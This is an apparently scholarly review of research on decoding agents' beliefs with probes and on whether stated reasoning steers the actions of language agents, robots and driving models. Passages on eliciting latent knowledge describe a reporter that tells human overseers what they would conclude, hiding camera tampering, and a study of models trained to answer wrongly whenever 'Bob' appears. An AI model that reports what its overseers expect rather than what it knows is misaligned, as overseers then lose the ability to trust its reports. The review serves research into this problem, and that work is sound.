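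Learning to report the objects may also have taught the agents to remember them. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by preventing the decoders' training from changing the network they read. The network learned only to predict what an agent would see next, and the decoders then learned to recover the agent's true position from the network's memory. In a simple grid, the decoded probabilities at first excluded only the positions the agent's moves had made impossible. When a wall came into view at step 32, they narrowed to three neighbouring positions, and about 20 steps later only the correct one remained.

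The memory kept track of objects only when they mattered for prediction. In a room where objects had no effect on the agent, information about them vanished once the agent turned away. In a similar room, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed everything it saw. There the memory retained the objects' locations, and the error in decoding them fell from 0.164 to 0.086 with one training method. When objects were always in the same places, decoders located them accurately, but Guo and colleagues think the decoders had memorised the places, so the answers probably came from the decoders rather than the agent's memory.

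The agents in this study moved at random, so their memory could not have influenced what they did. The decoders still extracted well-behaved probabilities from that memory.

Rewarding the effects of a report can replace explicit labels. *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined a language model that gave commands, an agent that carried them out, and a reporter that described the scene. The language model could not see the scene, and it was instructed to have the agent pick up one object if a "decider" object was close to the wall and a different one otherwise. The reporter saw the scene and chose between two sentences, one for "close to" the wall and one for "far from" it. It started without knowing what the sentences meant and learned to choose the true one from the task's reward alone.

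The language model already understood English, which tied the sentences to their ordinary meanings. If the reporter chose the wrong sentence, the agent tended to pick up the wrong object and receive no reward. This method doesn't require a label for each report, but it still requires access to the truth, since the environment had to check the decider's position to determine which object to reward. It also favours true reports only where false ones reduce the reward. The reports describe the object but can't express how confident the reporter is.

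### What would count as a belief?

Looking for the right label for a belief assumes that there is a belief to label. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what conditions an internal state of a language model would have to meet to count as a belief. Researchers who study people can often avoid this question by paying them to report honestly. Suppose that a person announces probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone who gives the claim probability p maximizes their expected payment by announcing x = p. A language model cannot collect the money and may not want it. Log loss also rewards honest probabilities, but training applies it to the decoder, so it elicits the decoder's best estimate, which may differ from the model's.

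Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that meets four criteria, each to some degree.

- **Accuracy:** on questions where the model should have true beliefs, what researchers decode is mostly true.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
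- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one would expect of a belief, when it produces its output.

Some critics reject the search for beliefs in language models because these models are only trained to predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. So language models could have beliefs, and the criteria are meant to help find out whether they do.

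Herrmann and Levinstein accept in principle that accuracy may be the wrong standard, since a model trained mostly on falsehoods could have reasonable but false beliefs. They still use accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test, and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, would explain a model's success. In practice, the greater problem is that many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of questions. "Most Westerners believe this" and "this is easy to verify online" would fit the labels almost as well. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

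Testing a model for coherence doesn't require labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not give high probability to both "even" and "odd". However, a complete and consistent fiction would also pass this test.

DaxDucks shows how reports can be accurate individually but incoherent together. The decoder for Roy and colleagues' one-hot messages chooses a room for each tag independently. If the agent has just seen all four tags and a new trial begins, each tag's old room should get a probability of 0.925. All four choices then match the old arrangement with probability 0.925⁴, or about 0.73, although the arrangement is unchanged with probability 0.90. Most of the messages that don't match the old arrangement put two tags in the same room, which the task does not allow.

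Use is the criterion closest to causal faithfulness, and researchers can test it by editing the representation. However, they can't easily tell how the edit should change the model's behavior unless they know its goal. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will write different things. In DaxDucks the goal is explicit, so researchers can work out which room an agent with a given belief should enter.

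Uniformity, meaning that the same decoding works on every question, matters most for finding out what a model believes about unsettled questions, because labels exist only for settled ones. If the decoding is uniform, researchers can fit it on questions whose answers they know and then apply it to the rest.

### Reports that match what people would think

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the main reason to doubt that step. It describes an imaginary AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still showed a diamond. To forecast this picture correctly, the predictor must have some internal record of the tampering. The designers add a reporter, which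 has access to the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The argument that this training may fail has five steps.

1. The predictor has information that people watching the camera lack.
2. People can provide reliable labels only for situations that they understand.
3. In those situations, what people conclude agrees with what the predictor's information implies.
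4. A reporter that translates the predictor's information and one that works out what a person would conclude therefore give the same answers in training, and get the same score.
5. The two give different answers when the camera is misleading, which is when people most need the reporter.

Christiano and colleagues call these reporters the direct translator and the human simulator. Training that scores only the answers doesn't favor the translator. If people mislabel some examples, it will favor the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. DaxDucks avoids this problem because its labels come from a program with access to every tag's location, so there is no observer with limited information to imitate.

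One response is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this helps but may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they would prefer not to compete with a system that is searching for ways around the sensors. Another objection is that their analysis assumes both the predictor and the person reason with a tidy network of probabilities, while real systems are messier. They answer that a method meant to work in every case should also work in a simple one, and that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. This answer is persuasive if the aim is a guarantee, but it is little help in estimating how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

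Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. In the table's example, "green" is the truthful answer, but "blue" is the honest one for an agent that missed the shuffle. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on the training objective will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an optimal agent that simulates the evaluator, provided that training doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others.

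Because of that condition, the theorem rules out certainty only for methods that judge agents by behaviour alone. It does not apply to training that examines an agent's internals or happens to favour direct translation. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to encourage direct translation and found possible counterexamples to each.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model wrote the wrong one, so a model's knowledge can remain readable when its output is false. But the researchers could check the probes because they had planted the errors and knew the right answers, and such a check would be impossible for the vault.

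### Do belief probes carry over to new settings?

Many researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a single direction in a model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. If one direction worked for every subject, it would satisfy uniformity. Recent studies suggest that these directions carry over between similar factual questions, but much less well to other kinds of task.

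Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four language models. They measured how often a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranked the false statement higher. In their main model, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements. The early layers mainly encoded a feature that matches truth in plain statements and reverses when "not" appears. By the middle layers, a direction that worked for both kinds of statement had become dominant, and the probes also worked well on negated statements.

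This explains at least some of the earlier failures with negation and suggests probing later layers. That doesn't solve the problem for harder tasks, because transfer became worse when checking a statement took several steps, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes trained directly on counting and arithmetic found a truth direction only in later layers. Instructing the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the directions, and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

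*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Probes generally failed on new tasks, although those trained on one set of factual-recall questions worked on other sets of such questions. The study concludes that different kinds of task use separate parts of a model's internal space, so no universal direction exists.

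*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, provides the best evidence that probes can transfer usefully even between quite different formats. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, probes trained on simple factual statements did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. But this is a modest achievement if the probes trained on MMLU were poor, and MMLU, like the simple statements, is largely about facts.

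A transfer may fail because the model represents truth differently in the new task, or because it never computed whether the statement was true and so had no belief to find. Success is ambiguous too, because the statements are labeled by whether they are true, not by what the model believes. The models in these studies are also small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might have more uniform representations.

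### When nobody can list or check the beliefs

The reward in DaxDucks depended only on where four tags were, so its designers could list every belief that mattered. For a household robot that fetches cups, the list might include whether the cup is clean, whether someone is using it, whether the floor is wet and which cup the owner meant. Rabinowitz and colleagues' other reason for doubting that their method would scale is that nobody can predict an agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world. They suggest learning a compact summary of those beliefs that people could query as needed. But answering new questions would depend on the kind of transfer that probes have so far only partly achieved.

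Many questions also have no answer that researchers could use as a label. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include whether humans have free will, whether most people benefit from multivitamins, and whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. These are among the questions where people would most like to know what a model thinks. Researchers can check whether the model's answers are coherent, and perhaps whether it uses them, but they can't check whether they are accurate.

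An agent and the people labeling its beliefs may not share the same concepts. Christiano and colleagues describe a person who thinks of a diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", and a predictor that records what is at each point in space. Translating between these is easy, because one can find the diamond's coordinates and see which description fits. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its designers divide the world into the same variables, but they acknowledge that very advanced systems might divide it differently. If a question is about something that has no counterpart in the system's model, it is unclear what an honest answer would be, and there may be no correct label even for someone who can read everything inside the system.

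## Do language-model agents act on their beliefs?

Language-model agents often act on their beliefs, but not reliably. An agent may make the wrong move even when its activations or answers contain a fact that should have changed its choice. In simulated households, agents also read a new fact but keep acting on an outdated belief. These two failures need different remedies, and several recent studies try to distinguish them.

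### Separating a bad belief from a bad choice

Part of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves through a grid with those of a planner that finds the shortest route. The comparison can show that a move was bad, but not why. Okcu and colleagues adapted the set-up to find out how much of the loss in performance comes from missing information and how much from failing to use the information available.

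Suppose an agent's belief b gives a probability to each state s that the world might be in, and V(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in that state. Regret is the value lost by not taking the best action. The expected regret of action a, averaged over the belief, is

Δ = E_b[max V(s, a′) − V(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all possible actions a′. It divides exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

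R = max E_b[V(s, a′)] − E_b[V(s, a)]

I = E_b[max V(s, a′)] − max E_b[V(s, a′)]

R, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not taking the action that looks best given the belief. I, the value of perfect information, is the gain from learning the true state before choosing.

For example, a robot assigns probability 0.8 to the cup being in the room on its left and 0.2 to it being in the room on its right. Entering the correct room earns 1 point, so going left would earn 0.8 points on average and going right would earn 0.2. The robot goes right. Its expected regret is 0.8, because a robot that knew where the cup was would earn 1 point. The belief-action gap accounts for 0.6 of this regret, which is the difference between going left and going right. The other 0.2 is the value of perfect information, which is the difference between knowing where the cup is and going left. If the robot had gone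 left, the gap would have been zero and its expected regret of 0.2 would have come entirely from missing information.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) addresses a related problem in long business simulations, where an agent may not notice that demand has shifted, or may notice and still place the wrong order. Comparing the agent with an all-knowing reference policy combines the losses from both failures. *STOCKTAKE* therefore uses a reference policy that has only the agent's information but draws the best inference from it. An agent that reasons badly from its evidence scores below this reference, but its R would be zero if it acted consistently on its mistaken belief.

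### A key, a door and a nine-by-nine grid

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step the model received a text drawing of the whole grid and a note of whether it held the key, but no record of earlier steps. It then wrote its reasoning and chose one of four moves. They collected 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move before writing any reasoning.

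The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs in two ways. They applied probes to activations at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They also asked the model direct questions, such as whether there was a wall immediately to its left. They used only the probes to calculate the gap, because a direct question requires a separate run and may lead the model to work out something it had not used in its decision.

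The values came from the agent's own choices, through a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It gives each state a value such that the agent's moves tend to lead to higher-valued states. The fitted model assumes that

P(a | s) = exp V(s, a) / Σ exp V(s, a′)

so a move that leads to a state worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
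|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become more diffuse. In states the probes had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. So the better agreement does not seem to come from a more precise representation of the grid.

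The size of the gap is uncertain because the value model predicted the agent's moves poorly. On new states, it was right 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four moves. A large gap may therefore mean that the value model misjudged the agent's preferences, and part of the gap's fall after reasoning may reflect the model's better fit. The agent could also see the whole grid, so an ideal belief would have contained no uncertainty, and the value of perfect information here reflects what the probes could not recover.

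A control experiment gives better evidence that the agent had information it did not use. In a separate four-room grid, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the best moves instead of the agent's moves, using the same activations as input. Accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations contained enough information to identify good moves that the agent often did not make. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because the best moves follow a consistent rule while the agent chose its moves with some randomness.

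In the three clearest individual failures, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked about the same grid, correctly answered that the direction was blocked. These cases show that an agent's action can contradict the model's correct answer, but three selected examples cannot show how often this happens.

### When does the agent settle on a move?

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose a move immediately, to track how its decisions formed. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average, and the median point at which it settled was 49 per cent of the way through. When the text contained an identifiable conclusion, the preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens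 (words or pieces of words) before the conclusion appeared.

When the model's preferred move changed, what it reported about the grid rarely changed. The researchers repeatedly asked it six questions about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. The model's preference switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers remained correct.

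The changes could still have involved beliefs. None of the questions asked which route was shortest, and a model's belief about that could change while it still reported every nearby wall correctly. The answers also helped predict when the agent was about to abandon a good move, so they were related to the decision even though they rarely changed with it.

### Editing the text and the activations

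Changing the reasoning text had a large effect on the agent's choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt. The effect was about as strong with only the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning, though in most reasoning texts no possible move has been mentioned by that point.

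The researchers could also change the model's preferred move by inserting one sentence, which claimed that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was correct. This always worked when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and worked in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The text therefore still affects the model's preference even when the choice appears settled. But the inserted sentence names a move, so the model may be following a suggestion. A false statement that a particular path is blocked would better test whether beliefs guide the choice.

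Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a site covering up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the site with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

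The agent may still use the information despite these weak effects. The edits covered only certain layers and directions, and the researchers had no edit known to work in this model to check their method against. The probe at this site measured how decided the model was, which the model may store differently from the move itself. The original prompt and earlier reasoning also remained in place, so the model could have used those tokens to recover whatever the edit changed.

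### Do stated probabilities guide choices?

Studies of other tasks offer mixed evidence on whether models act on what they write. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tests models that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. The models are instructed to calculate a score for each option that favours both high rewards and options they have rarely tried. The paper counts a model as "knowing" what to do if its written calculation ranks the right option highest, and as "doing" it if it then chooses that option. It reports that models sometimes calculate correctly which option is right but choose a different one.

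By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept or refuse contracts were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applied a stricter test to medical diagnosis. If a stated probability captures everything relevant to the model's choice, other details of the case should not help predict that choice once the probability is known. The probabilities often failed this test, but the failures were small for the strongest models. A result from a model as small as gpt-oss-20b may therefore overstate the gap between stated beliefs and actions in more capable models.

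### Does the action follow the relevant fact?

An agent might change its action whenever any part of its input changes, which would look like responsiveness to facts. To rule this out, Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested whether actions change with the decisive fact and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. The model chooses from six action codes, such as "option A", "veto" and "defer", and a correct answer is fixed in advance but not shown to the model. The score for each kind of fact is

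B = P(correct action | decisive fact changed) − P(action changed | irrelevant detail changed)

An agent that follows every cue scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never changes its action also scores 0.

Across 57,816 scored records from seven collections of prompts, agents given structured reasons, memories and constraints scored far higher than agents that lacked them and chose more randomly. In a later test with a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the decisive information reduced accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. Less thorough removals had reduced accuracy by only 0.041 on average across four models, probably because other parts of the prompt still revealed the answer.

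Jia also showed two models the decisive field alone, and both chose correctly every time. When the field came from a different event, accuracy fell below 2 per cent, and one model followed the misplaced field in 95.8 per cent of cases. But the field contained the code for an action, so this is close to a test of obeying instructions. The experimenter also supplied the facts, and "causal" in the title refers to changes in the prompt. The results show that actions can depend strongly on supplied text, but they are much weaker evidence about beliefs that an agent forms for itself.

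The binding score has some practical value. On 300 software bug reports, Jia tried to predict whether a model's top three guesses would include a file that needed changing. A baseline that used the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers and other features ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3 per cent of the time. Adding the binding score raised this to 93.5 per cent.

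### Agents that observe a fact and ignore it

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and writes commands. *Seeing Isn't Believing* describes an agent that needs a knife, reads that there is one on the table, and then writes that it still has to find one, an error the study calls observational neglect. In agents not trained for the task, neglect occurred in 20 per cent of failed attempts and 10 per cent of successful ones. The figures were 77 and 7 per cent for agents trained to imitate expert behaviour, and 70 and 7 per cent for agents trained by reinforcement learning. These figures do not show that training made neglect more common overall, because training may have removed other causes of failure.

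To see what such agents believed, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the overlooked fact and compared the model's scores for the two answers. They subtracted the preference it showed when asked the same question with no history:

β = [score(yes) − score(no)] with history − [score(yes) − score(no)] without history

In 100 cases where agents neglected an observation, they had no strong belief about the fact before acting. After choosing an action, but before seeing its result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved them only slightly towards the right one. The study calls this belief inertia. It persisted in 95 per cent of cases when the researchers removed all but the last two turns of history, so a long and crowded history is not the main explanation.

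The grid agent's actions did not follow from the information it had. The household agent did not update its belief after an observation, then acted on the mistaken belief, so its belief-action gap could be zero. This kind of failure is more likely in the household task because the agent must remember facts from earlier steps, whereas the grid agent saw everything afresh at each step.

The evidence that inertia causes neglect is weaker than it looks. The researchers selected cases in which the agent's next written thought ignored the observation, and they report that answers to their questions agreed with the next thought more than 90 per cent of the time. The selection therefore almost guarantees a wrong answer after the observation. When they added a description of the true state to the history, the answers became correct and the agents succeeded much more often. Like the explicit text in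 the grid, this shows that the agents could use the information, but repeating a fact just before a decision might help no matter what the original problem was.

Under the proposed remedy, the agent states what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and then rewrites its belief. For one model trained by reinforcement learning, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 70.8 to 79.1 per cent. An untrained model also did better with this procedure than with repeated reflection (49.8 against 46.3 per cent), while writing less. The study attributes the gain to surprise at a failed prediction. But under the ALFWorld prompt, the agent states its expectation only after seeing the observation, so the stated expectation may be a reconstruction.

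### Acting from written beliefs with stated uncertainty

The updated belief can still be overconfident. In Singh and colleagues' Agent-BRACE, one model writes beliefs and another acts on them. Each claim about the world carries one of seven certainty labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". The belief writer is not allowed to include plans or recommended actions, which makes the claims harder to treat as orders. Unlike Lidayan and colleagues' agents, the acting model also sees the latest observation, so it could ignore a false claim about something in view. For earlier observations, it has only the written claims.

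Having more than two levels of certainty seems to help. When Singh and colleagues trained versions with only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", average success in text adventures fell by 14.0 percentage points for the larger model and 4.5 for the smaller one. Training only the acting model, with the belief writer fixed, lowered success rates by 22.6 and 21.5 points compared with training both. The method's benefit was smaller in ALFWorld, where it succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time, against 27.9 per cent for an agent trained to act directly.

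The labels were not well calibrated, although they improved as evidence accumulated. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28. That is still worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50 per cent would score. The score is poor partly because the calculation treats "unknown" as a probability near zero, when it more naturally means that the evidence is missing. More than half of the claims labelled "unknown" were true.

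More accurate beliefs also do not always make an agent more successful. Training normally rewards the belief writer for claims that another model judges correct and up to date. Removing those rewards lowered the larger model's average success by 4 points but raised its success in the cooking game from 69.0 to 82.0 per cent. An agent that succeeds by relying on its written beliefs may therefore not be describing the world as accurately as it could.

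### Stated reasons and the position of the probe

If a model writes its reason before acting, researchers can check whether that reason was already present in its activations. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did this with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. Each conversation came from a scenario with one of five types of reason to speak, such as a factual error or an undefined term. Another model classified the reason the assistant gave in its reasoning.

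The researchers trained probes on cases where the stated reason matched the scenario's reason, then tested them on 89 cases where the two differed. Before any reasoning, the probes matched the stated reason in 25.8 per cent of cases and the scenario's reason in 34.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. After the reasoning, they matched the stated reason in 40.4 per cent and the scenario's reason in 20.2 per cent.

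The later result does not prove that the stated reason was the real one. By then the model had written the reason down, and its activations carried information about that text, so the probe may have detected only the written explanation. A probe applied before the reasoning avoids this problem but may come too early, since a model can arrive at a reason while writing. The early mismatch therefore does not prove that the model invented its reason. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people who classified 120 pieces of reasoning chose the same category only 38.3 per cent of the time.

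The decision to speak showed a similar pattern. A probe applied before the reasoning ranked a random "speak" case above a random "silent" case 66.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 63.1 per cent achieved using only the words of the conversation. The probe's score stayed near that level for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 97.6 per cent at the end. To test whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7 per cent of decisions. Replacing all of it with neutral filler of similar length changed 40.3 per cent. Fewer decisions changed when the model kept the first half of its reasoning than when it had only filler, which is modest evidence that the content mattered.

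The interpretation of the grid results also depends on where the probes were placed. The late probes examined the last three tokens of the reasoning, when the model was about to name a move and may have had little use for its coordinates. Location accuracy could have fallen because the location was easier to read at earlier tokens, which the model could still consult, rather than because the agent had lost track of where it was. The agent answered direct questions about its surroundings correctly about 83 per cent of the time, both before and after it chose a move.

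## Does the stated reasoning of robots and cars steer their movements?

The written reasoning of robots and cars can steer their movements, but its influence varies greatly between models. When researchers insert a sentence about an imaginary pedestrian into the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, the car brakes. In another driving model, ORION, a single repeated word shortens the planned path about twice as much as a coherent text that leads to braking. So reasoning text can change a movement even when its meaning has no effect.

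### From images to words to movements

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. Some of these models write out their reasoning first. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, receives camera images and an instruction, writes a few sentences about what is on the table and what to do next, and then produces ten steps of movement at once. Each step is seven numbers: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a car, writes one sentence, such as a reason to slow down. A separate component then produces a trajectory, the path the car will follow over the next few seconds.

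If o is what the model observes, z its reasoning text and a its movement, the probability of producing both is

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The movement in the last term depends on o as well as z, so the model can bypass its own text, as Roy and colleagues' re-routed decoder could. Writing can still help, since it gives the model many more steps of computation and may spell out a conclusion that is hard to reach directly from the images, but this design doesn't make the movement follow the text. In some models, the text cannot affect the movement at all. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) left a model called OmniDrive out of its tests because that model's path planner never receives the reasoning.

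The problem is older than these models. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), trained one network to control a car from video and another to explain its actions in a sentence. The controller's attention map gave some regions of the image more weight than others. For "introspective" explanations, the second network either used this map directly or learned to produce a similar one. For "rationalisations", it received the controller's actions as input but could draw on any region of the image to explain them. Sharing attention rules out some invented reasons, such as a traffic light to which the controller gave no weight. But one region can contain both a pedestrian and a parked car, and the attention map does not show which mattered. The explanations also had no influence on the car, so they could at best describe the cause of a movement.

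### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves a model's decisions. Developers usually train driving models first to imitate annotated examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for accurate trajectories. The reinforcement stage could improve the driving without improving the reasoning.

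The researchers compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new reasoning was better, but it also improved when both versions misdescribed the scene and when the older reasoning was better. This is modest evidence that driving can improve independently of reasoning, since it comes from one annotator and some groups were small. The comparison also assessed the quality of the reasoning, and even a well-written reason may have no effect on the car's path.

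Training a model to drive can make it worse at reasoning about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on causal questions about traffic scenes than the general-purpose models they were built from.

### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues divide a driving decision into a chain:

observation o → scene description z₁ → justification z₂ → manoeuvre z₃ → trajectory a

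For example, the model might describe a fallen tree in its lane and an empty lane beside it, explain that it must go around the tree, choose "lane change left", and output 24 points along a path. In their strictest definition of a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites the manoeuvre with z₃′, then

p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

where "do" marks an intervention. The new manoeuvre alone determines the trajectory, and the image cannot restore the old one.

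Testing this throughout training would be impractical, so they check whether the steps agree. R(u, v) is 1 if step v is consistent with step u and 0 otherwise. A complete trace passes if

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a) = 1

The last factor detects a trajectory that matches the named manoeuvre but not the reason given for it, such as a lane change at full speed after a stated reason that calls for slowing down.

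A faithful model must be consistent. Each of its steps comes from the one before, so neighbouring steps agree. The justification can affect the trajectory only through the manoeuvre, so the justification and trajectory also agree. Every factor is therefore 1. Consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the model can produce a trajectory that agrees with its text without using that text.

The first half of this argument holds only if a step that depends on the previous one also agrees with it. A car that turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" would satisfy the causal definition but fail the consistency check. The causal definition is also too strict for a real car, because the words "turn right" do not describe the shape of the junction. Under a more realistic standard, the words would determine which manoeuvre the car makes and the image would determine its exact path.

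### The Pinocchio critic

Foutter and colleagues turned the consistency checks into a training reward. They collected 40,000 driving examples, including some with inserted contradictions, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict these labels, and rewarded a driving model both for accurate trajectories and for links that Pinocchio predicted to be consistent.

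They tested the result on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Traces with every link consistent | Trajectory error relative to accuracy-only training |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.7% | +47% |
| Trajectory accuracy only | 43.4% | – |
| Similarity to expert reasoning, scored by a judge model | 57.5% | +3% |
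| Trajectory accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | +4% |

The 4 and 18 per cent improvements in faithfulness that the study reports are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it. The gain over the judge model came from the links to the trajectory. Pinocchio scored lower on whether the scene description fitted the image, at 69.2 against 76.9 per cent. Gemini also scored these results, so the driving model may partly have learned Gemini's standards of consistency. Because the scores measure consistency, the gains do not show that the text had more control over the car.

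A second test changed the scene and let each model write its own reasoning. Gemini edited 66 images to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way. The model trained with Pinocchio gave suitable reasoning and a matching trajectory in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance.

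When the trajectory and reasoning were scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained model's trajectory responded properly to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2 per cent. The car therefore responded properly without proper reasoning in at least nine scenes, probably because the image affected the trajectory directly.

### Editing a car's reasoning

Manalu and colleagues tested the influence of the text itself. They edited the reasoning of four driving models, kept the images and other inputs the same, and measured how far the trajectory moved. Any change of wording might move it slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

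Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between two trajectories. For scale, they compared Δ with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text. Reversing the decision, negating it or substituting one from another scene moved the trajectory 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. The researchers call this weak, but blanking the cameras removes the view of the road, so even a complete change of plan might score well below 100 per cent. In ORION and another model, AutoVLA, these edits moved the trajectories an average of only 3 per cent on the same measure. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged 16 per cent, so having some text in place affected these two models more than its meaning did.

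AutoVLA's trajectories nevertheless usually matched its stated reasoning. When the reasoning specified a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. The reasoning has high correlational faithfulness but little causal faithfulness. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the reasoning and the trajectory.

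Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its car ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This figure probably understates the agreement, because many of the model's statements concern small nudges within a lane, and on a curved road the car ends up well to one side whichever way it nudges.

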